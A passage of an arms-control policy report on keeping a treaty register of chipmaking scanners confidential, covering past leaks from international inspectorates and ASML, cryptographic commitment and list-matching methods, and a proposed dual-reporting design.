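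IAEA staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and they must keep it secret even after they leave. According to the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), which reproduces a letter from Iran, departing staff must affirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents and promise never to pass on or publish what they learned.

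The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules. A member state can mark anything it supplies as confidential, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then handles it at one of three levels, depending on how much harm a leak would do: Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) uses a detailed customer list, with the quantities sold to each customer, as an example of Highly Protected information. A scanner manufacturer's sales records would fit that description. The state chooses the level for its own information, and the OPCW can't lower it without the state's written consent.

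A high classification level sets how recipients must protect a declaration, though it doesn't keep the declaration from other governments. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, member states routinely receive one another's declarations to check compliance. A scanner treaty that copied this rule would have the same weakness as the test ban's shared data, however Samsung's entries were classified.

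Other parts of the annex would suit a scanner register better. Where possible, the OPCW must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that expire five years after they leave, although their general duty not to disclose has no end date. Five years would be short for scanners, which can stay in the same fab for decades.

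If a member state alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW's own penalties for former staff are mild: a written censure, a ban on future employment there, or the loss of some financial benefits. Under the annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a chipmaker could not expect it to pay for a leaked secret.

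A state that is unhappy with the investigation can take the case to a Confidentiality Commission. According to OPCW (2016), the commission has 20 members, who serve in a personal capacity and can hear disputes between two states or between a state and the secretariat. The OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) describes plans for the commission to practise with a mock conciliation and arbitration, with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration. A similar commission could decide who was to blame for a leak of scanner records, but only after a rival had obtained them.

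### Inspectors and American eavesdropping in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) spent most of the 1990s searching for Iraq's banned weapons. The security forces that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone who listened to their radios would learn about both the concealment and his protection.

The eavesdropping began with UNSCOM's approval. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a *Washington Post* article from January 1999 that describes how inspectors carried commercial radio receivers into Iraq in 1996 and 1997. They could not decode what they recorded, so they sent it to Britain, Israel and the United States. In March 1998 the United States took over with automatic equipment that relayed the signals to its National Security Agency. US officials gave the parts they considered relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his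 deputy, and kept the rest.

UNSCOM could not independently check whether it was getting everything relevant. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the agency's headquarters and look at the raw material.

The Clinton administration confirmed the operation in January 1999. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the administration argued that UN resolutions called on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same forces to guard both its leader and its weapons. Press reports said the information had also helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

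A second and more serious allegation followed in March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* says the *Post* reported that US technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. According to the *Post*, which relied on unnamed US officials, the antennas picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about them. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not say whether UNSCOM had been told. Unlike the first operation, which is a matter of record, the hidden antennas remain a well-sourced allegation.

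Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and stopped the monitoring in October, before either disclosure. But the disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Russia wanted to abolish the commission, Butler did not seek another term, and a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors instead of experts on loan from governments.

The UN soon replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. This mattered because governments had lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid them, the Mail & Guardian explains. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, took only a quarter of his 270 staff from UNSCOM. He recruited from 44 countries, three times as many as before, and 27 of the staff were American.

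In Iraq, the United States misused the inspectors' access and equipment, not a file of declarations. The same could happen under a scanner treaty even if nobody leaked the register. A camera installed to monitor one scanner in a Chinese fab could also record the machines around it, or carry a hidden transmitter. American chipmakers would have the same worry about any equipment China supplied.

### What has Iran accused the IAEA of?

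Iran has complained about leaks from the IAEA since at least 2005, when it protested that Western media were getting the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met to discuss them. In a 2021 letter, it said that more than 1,000 people could read these reports on a website for member states. It also accused a former senior official of breaking his duty of confidentiality, and asked the IAEA to consider a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's.

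Iran is right about the reports, which news agencies often quote on the day that governments receive them. But so many people read the reports that an early news story does not show that IAEA staff leaked anything. The reports are also much less detailed than the inspectors' files.

In June 2025, Iranian media made a far graver accusation. They published what they described as captured Israeli documents, and said that these showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed. No independent source has publicly confirmed this. Israel could also have learned some names elsewhere, such as from the UN Security Council's 2007 sanctions list, which included Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was assassinated in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, who died in the Israeli attacks of June 2025.

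Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, rejected the related charge that his agency had helped bring about those attacks, and pointed out that the report Iran objected to contained little new. On 31 May 2025 the agency had told the Board that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. Grossi said this dated back some years.

If the IAEA is right, the country under inspection was reading the inspectors' papers. Under a scanner treaty, such a leak could do more damage than one to a commercial rival, because a government that knew which fab the inspectors suspected could hide evidence before they arrived. The secretariat's notes on a country would therefore need at least as much protection as the country's own declarations.

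### Break-ins from outside

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo posted the contact details of more than 100 scientists who had worked with the IAEA, and called on them to press for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reports that the agency confirmed the theft and said the data came from an old server it had shut down some time before. The Associated Press (2012) reported that IAEA experts had already been working on a possible weakness in that server. Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) adds that nobody had wiped it.

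Parastoo later claimed to have confidential material too. The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information* quotes Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert, who thought the stolen data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy, not inspections. The only proven loss is a list of contacts. A scanner register is hardly bigger, so one forgotten backup could hold all of it.

The attempt on the OPCW in April 2018 was more professional. Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russians beside the organisation's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into wireless networks in the boot of their hire car. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The Netherlands expelled the men and in October identified them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia called the visit routine, but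 the evidence against the men is strong, and the Dutch published photographs of their equipment and passports. As far as the public record shows, they got no data that day.

The Dutch security services, not the OPCW, stopped them. This favors putting a secretariat in a country with good counterintelligence, and it counts somewhat against Vienna. For decades Austrian law punished spying only when it harmed Austria, so a scanner treaty would need a firmer commitment from the host.

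In 2015 ASML disclosed that hackers had broken into part of its network. It said it had found no evidence that they had taken valuable files.

### Insiders and a printing mistake

Most of ASML's known losses involved people who had worked for it. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a software company founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had stolen its trade secrets. In its annual report published in February 2023, ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It said the theft might have broken export control rules but was not material to its business. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian former employee to three years in prison for sharing information about chip technology with Russia.

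The two court cases are proven. The 2023 case rests on ASML's own account, which is short on detail but credible, since the company gained nothing by admitting the theft. In all three cases, the thieves took technology. There is no public sign that they took records of where customers' scanners are, perhaps because few people have had a use for such records. A treaty would change that, because a scanner's location would become evidence of compliance or cheating.

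Confidential information has also leaked from international bodies. In 2019 somebody leaked an internal OPCW assessment that conflicted with the organisation's published findings on an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Director-General ordered an investigation, which found in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. Their supporters saw them as whistleblowers. A scanner treaty would face the same difficulty, because an employee who thought the secretariat was ignoring a missing scanner might well give the file to a newspaper.

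In 2009 the US government itself leaked such data. The United States had just brought its Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force, and the president sent Congress a draft of the declaration that would go to the agency. The Government Printing Office then posted all 266 pages online. They described hundreds of civilian nuclear sites and activities, and gave the location of a store of highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The document stayed up for several weeks, until a newsletter on government secrecy drew attention to it.

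The pages were marked "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", a label from the IAEA's system, but the officials who handled them did not take this to prohibit publication. Officials later told Congress's auditors that the release did not seem to have damaged national security. The facts are undisputed. This is the only case here in which the leaked document was a country's declaration to an international inspectorate, and the country itself leaked it before the inspectorate had received it.

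### Different leaks need different protection

| Kind of leak | Cases | What would help a scanner register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in from outside | IAEA 2012, OPCW 2018 (failed), ASML 2015 | Few copies, no connection to the internet, destruction of old disks |
| Theft or disclosure by insiders | ASML's former employees, OPCW 2019 | Access to one country's file at a time, alarms for bulk copying, a protected way to report concerns |
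| Publication by mistake | United States 2009 | One named official who must approve any release, and markings with force in national law |
| Inspectors used for espionage | UNSCOM | Staff whom the secretariat hires and pays, and equipment that the host country can take apart first |

These measures can't replace one another. A secrecy agreement would not have stopped the Russians in The Hague, and a disconnected server would not have stopped the Government Printing Office. Encryption does not stop someone who has permission to read the file from leaking it.

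Some of the measures also conflict. Letting China dismantle an inspector's camera would reassure it that the camera has no hidden antenna, but would teach its engineers how to fool the camera. One answer is for inspectors to bring two identical cameras and let China choose which to take apart and which to install.

### Can the cases rank the three custodians?

Counting the cases would make ASML look the least safe and national governments the safest, but the count depends heavily on who has to own up:

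known leaks = actual leaks × share that somebody discovers × share that becomes public.

The number of known leaks may not show who leaks more, because a manufacturer may disclose a larger share of its leaks than a government does. ASML has shareholders to warn, whereas a government can classify evidence of its leaks. Suppose a manufacturer has four leaks, discovers two and publishes both, while a national authority has 20, discovers ten and admits to one. Outsiders would know of two leaks from the manufacturer and one from the authority. The 2009 leak became known because it consisted of publishing the information, and the eavesdropping in Iraq became known because officials talked to reporters.

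The leaks also can't sensibly be converted into rates for comparison. The IAEA has kept files since the 1950s, well over a hundred governments report to it, and ASML is a single company that attracts thieves for reasons unrelated to any treaty. Even a record with no leaks would prove little, because a custodian with a 14% chance of a leak every year would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 20 years without one.

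The cases are better evidence about who attacks. The United States exploited UNSCOM, Russia targeted the OPCW and, by the IAEA's account, Iran obtained the agency's documents. Each government belonged to the organisation concerned or, in UNSCOM's case, to the UN. A scanner secretariat would have to guard its files against its own members first. Moving the register to ASML or to national authorities would not remove the threat from those governments, which have spied on companies and on one another for much longer.

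The number of past leaks doesn't show how much a single leak can expose. The 2009 mistake revealed only American sites. If a secretariat's printing office had made the same mistake with a scanner register, every party's fabs would have been listed online for those weeks.

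## Can the records be checked without being disclosed?

The simplest way to protect the records is to send the secretariat less information, but inspectors still need enough to catch a false record. Office rules, which the IAEA has used for decades, can partly meet both aims. Cryptography can go further, because it lets a country fix the contents of its register on one day and show them to inspectors later, one entry at a time. For arms control, the cryptographic methods are mostly designs.

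### Rules before cryptography

INFCIRC/153, like the test ban treaty, lets the organisation that verifies compliance request only the information it needs. Under such a rule, records of a scanner's upgrades and operating status could stay at the fab for inspectors to read there, since they reveal more about the fab's business than the scanner's serial number does.

A country could go further and report only a total, such as 350 immersion scanners. This would hide which companies own them and where they are. But a total is easy to fake, because a government could leave out one scanner, count another twice and still arrive at the right number.

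Delaying disclosure protects information that loses its value quickly. The month a fab starts a new production line matters a great deal to a rival at the time, but much less two years later. The treaty's other members would also want this information, as early warning of a build-up. The secretariat could therefore receive status changes promptly and release them to other governments after two years.

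A reading room, where visitors can read records but not copy them, protects a long technical file well. It protects a register less well, because a visitor might only need to memorize the ten addresses where a country keeps its best machines.

The strongest of these rules lets a state keep its most sensitive nuclear plant designs at home, as long as IAEA inspectors can readily see them again. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat describe another option, in which a state can have the IAEA draw a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive part of a plant. Inspectors normally stay out of this "black box" during routine inspections and account for what enters and leaves it.

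Both ideas would suit a fab. The full register could stay in the national authority's office, where inspectors would compare it with what they had seen on site. Inspectors could also treat a hall of EUV scanners as a black box, counting the machines once and then watching the doors. This is practical because each machine is the size of a bus, but inspectors would miss any upgrade that engineers made inside.

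When inspectors examine records on the premises, the inspected country keeps the file and could change it between visits. A paper file can be kept in a sealed cabinet, but a digital file needs an equivalent safeguard.

### Sealing a record with a code

A hash function is a public calculation that turns any text into a code of fixed length, typically 256 bits (64 characters). Changing one digit of the text changes the whole code. With a good hash function, nobody can find two texts that give the same code, or work out an unpredictable text from its code.

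A country can use one to make a cryptographic commitment:

c = H(record, r),

where H is the hash function and r is a long random number. The country publishes c and keeps the record and r to itself. When inspectors later ask to see the record, the country gives them both, and they repeat the calculation. If the result is c, the record is the one that the country fixed at the start.

The random number r is needed because scanner records are easy to guess. With 10,000 possible serial numbers and 500 possible sites, there are only 5 million combinations, and a laptop could hash them all in seconds and look for the published code. Extra fields don't help much. Five models, four kinds of status and 365 possible inspection dates raise the number to 36.5 billion, which a good graphics card could get through in about a minute. If r is 256 bits long, it has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values,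 which is far too many to try.

### An escrow for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied commitments to a harder case than chipmaking. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of any deal. North Korea would see such a declaration as a list of targets for an American attack if the talks failed. Taiwan could object to listing its scanners for a similar reason.

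Their solution is to commit to the whole declaration at once and open it site by site:

1. North Korea lays a grid over its map, with points one minute of latitude or longitude apart. This gives 151,200 points, of which perhaps 100 to 200 have a site to declare.
2. It makes a commitment for every point, including the empty ones.
3. It hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last code its root.
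4. It hands over the root, which would fit on a slip of paper.
5. To open one site, it supplies that site's record and the few codes needed to recalculate the root. The inspectors learn nothing about the other points.

Each record also has layers. The first gives the site's type, coordinates and status, along with a code that commits North Korea to further details, such as the number of warheads. North Korea can keep those details secret until just before an inspection. The inspectors contribute a random number to each commitment, which proves that North Korea made it after receiving the number.

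For later updates, Philippe and colleagues suggest that the country sign each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one, so that it could never deny or replace an earlier declaration. They published a design with sample codes for an invented storage site but did not report a trial with real inspectors. Their design followed one in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), which aimed to confirm upper limits on numbers of warheads.

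A scanner register could use serial numbers instead of map points. With 10,000 possible serial numbers, the tree would have 14 levels, and opening one record would take 14 extra codes, totaling less than half a kilobyte. Each serial number would have exactly one place in a country's tree, so the country could not list the same scanner at two fabs. If the Dutch authority asked about scanner 90417, Norvale's country would have to open that scanner's place in the tree and show either a record or a blank.

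The map version would help with suspicious buildings. In the North Korean design, if the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates and North Korea reveals the declaration's entry for that point. If the site is declared, it can wait for an ordinary inspection. If the entry is blank, North Korea must allow a special inspection. Naming the coordinates reveals where the asking side's intelligence services are looking, so inspectors would do better to wait until they are at the gate of a suspected fab before asking about it.

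### How much does a sample catch?

Opening a record shows only that the country hasn't changed it. Somebody still has to go to the fab and find the machine. To limit how much the country discloses, inspectors could open a random sample and physically check those scanners. The chance of finding at least one false record comes from the same formula as for spot checks on openly declared scanners, which statisticians call hypergeometric:

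P = 1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n).

If 20 of the 350 committed records are false and inspectors open 35 at random, a tenth of the register, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − C(330, 35) ÷ C(350, 35)).

Smaller frauds are much more likely to escape:

| False records among 350 | Chance that checking 35 finds at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
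| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 89% |

When only one record is false, the chance of finding it equals the share of the register that inspectors open. A 90% chance means opening 315 of the 350 records, which leaves only 35 secret. Repeated sampling has the same problem. If inspectors drew a new random sample of 35 records every quarter for five years, they would have an 88% chance of finding a single record that stayed false throughout, but they would also have opened about 88% of the records at least once. Since even one missing scanner could matter, a treaty would have to choose between keeping the records private and being nearly certain of finding a single false one.

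The country must not be able to predict or influence the draw, or it would make sure that inspectors saw only true records. It should therefore publish its commitments before the draw. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes such a draw for missile silos. A state that had promised to limit its deployed missiles would make a cryptographically protected declaration, and a public source of random numbers would select the silos that it had to show were empty. Satellites could then look into the silos, but they can't see into a fab, so inspectors would have to visit under a scanner treaty. INFCIRC/153 already lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

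Inspectors cannot find a scanner that the country never declared by sampling its records. If a country owns 370 scanners and commits to 350 true records, inspectors can open every record and find nothing wrong. To find the other 20 scanners, they would need another source, such as a tip about a building or a second set of records.

### Comparing two sealed lists

A second set of records is hard to check against the first if both sides want to keep theirs private. Suppose the Dutch authority and Norvale's authority each commit to the serial number 90417. Each uses a different random number to stop outsiders from guessing the serial number, so the two codes have nothing visible in common and the lists don't match.

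The obvious shortcuts would not keep the serial numbers secret. Without random numbers, the codes would match, but anyone could guess the serial numbers. If the two authorities shared one secret random number, outsiders could not guess them, but each authority could still test all 10,000 serial numbers against the other's list.

They need a joint procedure, and cryptographers have developed a family of them under the name private set intersection. One of the oldest works like a box with two padlocks, where the order of locking makes no difference:

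1. Both sides turn each serial number into a large number h by the same public rule.
2. The Dutch raise each of theirs to a secret power a and send the results. In the right number system, nobody can feasibly work out a from them.
3. Norvale's authority raises those numbers to its own secret power b and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own list, raised to b.
4. The Dutch raise that second list to a. Since (h<sup>a</sup>)<sup>b</sup> = (h<sup>b</sup>)<sup>a</sup>, a serial number on both lists now gives the same result.

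Suppose the Dutch list has 60 exported scanners, and the other side declares 59 of them plus eight from other manufacturers. The Dutch learn which of their scanners is missing from the declaration, and that the declaration has 67 entries. They don't learn the serial numbers of the eight scanners from other manufacturers or where any of the machines are.

Either side could cheat by submitting a false list. The Dutch could add every possible serial number to theirs and learn everything on Norvale's, so both sides should commit to their lists beforehand and agree on a maximum length. Norvale's authority could enter the serial number of a scanner that it had moved to a secret fab. The lists would still match, and only a visit to the declared site would show that the scanner was gone. Private matching is better at catching a careless authority or a dishonest company than a dishonest government.

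### Split keys and hidden totals

A country can also refuse to open its commitments. If it left the treaty and destroyed its file, the other members would have only a list of meaningless codes when they most wanted to know what it owned.

To guard against this, the country could deposit an encrypted copy and split the key among several holders. The usual method represents the key as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and gives each holder a different point on the line. One holder's point is consistent with every possible key, but any two points determine the line and so reveal the key. With a curve instead of a line, the treaty could require three or more holders to combine their points.

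Suppose five institutions hold parts of the key and any three can open the file. If each has a 10% chance of being hacked or bribed, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least three parts is about 0.9%. If each also has a 10% independent chance of losing its part, the chance that too few remain to open the file is about 0.9% as well. These low figures depend largely on the holders being independent. Three allied governments that held parts could agree to open a rival's file, so each country should have a say in who holds the parts of its own key.

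Other members would also want to know that the deposited copy was genuine. If the country encrypted each record separately, the holders could open the same 35 records the inspectors had drawn and compare them with the commitments.

Another group of methods proves a fact about closed records. Some commitments can be added up without opening them. The country seals a 1 for each scanner of a given type and a 0 for each blank place in its register, using

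commitment = g<sup>v</sup> × h<sup>r</sup>,

where v is the 1 or 0, r is again random, and g and h are fixed public numbers. Multiplying all the commitments gives a commitment to the total, which the country can open without opening any single record. It must also prove that every v is 0 or 1, or it could hide 50 scanners behind one entry of −50. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can do this. It can also show that the total is below a limit without giving the total.

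Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine commitments with compact zero-knowledge proofs in a protocol for tracking warheads. Each warhead gets a cryptographic "passport", and a country can show that it is keeping to the treaty's limits without revealing its warhead data. They present this as a way to avoid intrusive physical inspections. But the proof covers only warheads that have passports, so it can't replace a search for hidden ones. For scanners, such proofs would be most useful if a treaty capped the number each country could own, but MIRI's draft restricts transfers instead.

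### What did the Finnish trial test?

The closest thing to a working example is SLAFKA, a prototype that Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, launched in March 2020 with the Stimson Center, an American think tank, and the University of New South Wales. It keeps nuclear accounts on a blockchain, with several participants holding copies of the same records. Each new block of entries includes a hash of the block before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain from that point on. Participants can check the chain even if encryption prevents them from reading the entries.

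STUK had practical reasons to try this. It matched shipments to receipts by running a script by hand, which worked only if both the sender and the receiver were in Finland. Operators sent their reports to the European Commission by unencrypted email. STUK, the Commission and the IAEA did not compare the balances in their databases, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time. Finland was also preparing to bury spent fuel more than 400 metres underground, where nobody could count it again, and would then have to rely on its records.

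The partners built the prototype from STUK's existing accounting database using Hyperledger Fabric, software for private ledgers (Stimson Center, *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control*). A facility sees only the material that it holds or is about to receive, while the regulator sees everything (Stimson Center, *Launching SLAFKA*). The Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial* demonstrates how one facility records a shipment, another records its receipt, and the regulator marks the material as verified after physically inspecting it.

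All three would carry over easily to scanners, and the number of records would not be a problem. An American demonstration of a similar ledger simulated 75,000 uranium cylinders and handled about 150,000 shipments a year, far more than the scanner trade would produce.

SLAFKA did not test what would happen if the regulator lied. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the regulator, STUK, describing it as a pilot to investigate whether a blockchain could solve the problems of long-term nuclear record-keeping. Only STUK can mark an entry as verified, and its partners were a think tank and a university, not rival governments. Under a treaty, each national authority would have that power over its own country's entries unless the designers gave it to international inspectors.

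A register of a few thousand scanners probably doesn't need a ledger. The signed chain of commitments that Philippe and colleagues propose would also expose any change to an old record, and other members would hold only codes. With a ledger, each participant might hold an encrypted copy of the records and have decades to try to decrypt it.

### False records, repeated questions and untrusted software

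Every cryptographic method here starts from what the country enters, so a commitment to a false record is still valid. The commitment does have some value, because the country can't change the record later. If a satellite photographs crates outside an undeclared building, the authority can't go back and add a scanner at that site to the record.

Many true answers together can also reveal too much. If other members could ask for proof that China's immersion total was below any number they chose, and knew it was between 0 and 1,023, they could find the exact total in ten questions by first asking whether it was below 512, then halving the remaining range each time. They could also work out Norvale's figure by subtracting the total for its country's other chipmakers from the total for all of them. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance and count how often anyone asks them.

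Quarterly updates can leak information in a similar way. If a country published a code for every record and replaced only the codes of records that had changed, outsiders could see how many scanners had moved or changed status. The country should instead choose new random numbers for every record each quarter, or publish only the root of the tree.

Inspectors and governments also have to trust the software. If a program chose predictable values of r, its commitments would look normal, but anyone who knew how it chose them would again need only 5 million guesses. The risk is realistic, since in 2014 the US standards agency withdrew a random-number generator after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had put a back door in it.

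Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side propose a hash function it trusts, and that they combine the two so that the result is secure if either one is. China and the United States both have national standards they could propose. The functions must be combined carefully, because publishing the two codes side by side would stop a country from changing its records, but a weakness in either function could still reveal the records.

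*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses computing devices that both sides have vetted, but for the much larger problem of monitoring thousands of AI chips in a data centre. It warns that many of the technologies still need to be built or to face serious attempts to break them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), which covers how to check that nobody has tampered with chips during production, finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends neutral verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing. Comparing two lists of scanners is far simpler. An old laptop in a locked room could do it, and both sides could watch someone destroy the laptop afterwards.

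### Secrets that must last for decades

A scanner's location may need protection for 30 years. Few cryptographers would promise that an encrypted file will stay unreadable that long, and events in 2026 have made that promise harder to make.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always been present in the underlying mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the "post-quantum" standards that NIST, the US standards agency, has issued to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

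Those who found the flaw told the US government first and are withholding their methods. Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms, and Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that he understands those who know are sworn to secrecy. For a treaty, this is worse than a published flaw because, if the register relied on one of those algorithms, the United States might know how to read China's records without China knowing they were exposed.

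In its advice of 2 December, the NSA listed algorithms that organisations should find in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list that elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit keys, which is very common, is probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The list also includes pairing-based cryptography. His reading is persuasive but unconfirmed. If he is right, it matters for the more elaborate tools, because engineers commonly build private set intersection on 256-bit elliptic curves, and many of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs use pairings.

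A future break would do different damage to each tool. Someone who had recorded the messages of the padlock procedure could recover a secret power, test all 10,000 serial numbers and read both lists. With the commitments that add up, an attacker could forge the total in a new declaration but still could not read the records behind old ones, because for every possible v there is some r that gives the same commitment.

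Post-quantum standards are the natural replacement, but recent attacks have raised doubts about them too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. On 30 November the company published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of NIST's main standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that using this attack on the standards themselves would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the new attack outperforms older ones only on problems much larger than those in use. NIST (2026) says it remains confident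 in its standards, but Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

The review group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one scheme. Replacing a scheme would protect new scanner records, but not an encrypted copy that a spy had already taken. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later.

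Hash-based commitments are safer. Nothing made public in December points to a weakness in the main hash functions, and a country can commit to its records again with a new function if the old one comes into doubt. The country can also make r much longer than the code, say 1,024 bits for a 256-bit code. Each possible record would then produce the same code for a huge number of values of r, so even someone who could reverse the hash function should be unable to tell which record was true. The longer r adds about 100 bytes per scanner.

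The emergency copy doesn't have to depend on encryption either. The line-and-points method works on any data, not only on keys, so a country could split the records themselves among the five holders. Each share would be as large as the whole register, about four megabytes. Fewer than three shares would reveal nothing, however good codebreakers became. Officials would have to deliver the shares by hand, because sending them over an encrypted line would make the records' secrecy depend on encryption again.

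## Can the three arrangements be combined?

Cryptography can stop a government from changing a false record, but showing that the record is false usually takes a second source. A treaty could provide one by having national authorities and manufacturers report separately on the same scanners to a secretariat, which would compare their lists. The design below combines elements of the nuclear, chemical and narcotics systems and is not an existing proposal. It partly resembles Scher and Thiergart's plan for AI chips, which calls for a reliable first count followed by continuous monitoring.

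### Two reports and one comparison

The system would work in five steps:

1. Each national authority lists every covered scanner in its territory by serial number, model, status and a code for the site. It keeps the addresses, upgrades and running hours at home, under a cryptographic commitment.
2. Each manufacturer lists every covered scanner it has sold, with the country and site code where its staff last saw the machine, and the date. It reports directly to the secretariat, because a report that passed through its government could change on the way.
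3. Both commit to their lists on the same day, before the secretariat opens either one. Otherwise an authority could wait for the manufacturers' list and copy it.
4. The secretariat matches the lists by serial number and records which entries disagree.
5. Inspectors get the addresses from the national authority and check the machines.

A thief who copied the secretariat's file would learn how many scanners each country had and how they were grouped, but not their addresses. Someone who knew the industry could still guess which codes stood for the largest fabs. Private matching could hide more, but everyone would have to trust more software.

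### 205 declared, 212 delivered

Suppose an authority declares 205 immersion scanners, while the manufacturers' records put 212 in the country. It looks as if seven are missing, but the serial numbers show a bigger problem:

| Where the serial number appears | Scanners |
| --- | --- |
| On both lists | 203 |
| Only on the manufacturers' list | 9 |
| Only on the authority's list | 2 |

The totals differ by seven because nine serial numbers appear only on the other list and two appear only on the authority's, so 11 entries need explaining. If the authority's list had also contained nine serial numbers missing from the other, the totals would have been equal despite 18 unmatched entries.

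Each kind of mismatch can have an innocent or a guilty cause:

| What the lists show | Innocent cause | Guilty cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manufacturer shipped the scanner last month, but the authority doesn't list it | It is still at sea | Someone diverted the crates |
| The manufacturer last saw it in 2019, and the authority doesn't list it | The owner scrapped it or sold it abroad without telling the manufacturer | It is in an undeclared fab |
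| An engineer serviced it last month, but the authority doesn't list it | A clerk left it out | The owner or the government is hiding it |
| Only the authority lists it | The owner bought it second-hand from abroad | A foreign seller reported it scrapped and smuggled it in |

A single typing error would produce an unmatched entry on each list. If a clerk entered 90417 as 90471, the first number would appear only on the manufacturers' list and the second only on the authority's. Two such errors would account for both of the authority's extra entries and two of the manufacturers' nine, leaving seven unexplained.

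The lists alone can't show whether a mismatch has an innocent cause, but some mismatches are more suspicious than others. An undeclared scanner that an engineer serviced last month is harder to explain than one that nobody has seen since 2019. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) suggests giving every attempted match of nuclear shipments a graded score, which could help the IAEA decide where to inspect.

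A national authority working alone would have had 205 entries and no sign of a problem, so if a chipmaker had deceived it, it would have had no particular reason to look for more machines. The manufacturers alone would have had 212 entries, some of them old, and would not have known which scanners the government had left out.

A secretariat that received reports only from governments might have caught the recent cases by comparing Dutch export reports with the importer's declarations. For a scanner delivered in 2019, it would have depended on old export files, which may not exist for models that didn't need a Dutch licence then.

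### How often do honest reports disagree?

The IAEA compares reports of nuclear shipments with reports of their arrival, a process it calls transit matching. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) says the agency receives reports of about 500,000 transfers a year. Software matches about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries. Staff have to work through the rest by hand, and some stay unmatched for years or decades.

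A failed automatic match rarely means that uranium is missing. Officials at a 2016 workshop practised on cases such as a ship that returned to port with engine trouble after its government had reported the export, and an exporter that had entered the code of a closed plant. Matches can also fail because nuclear-weapon states report some transfers voluntarily, so the sender may report a shipment that the receiver doesn't.

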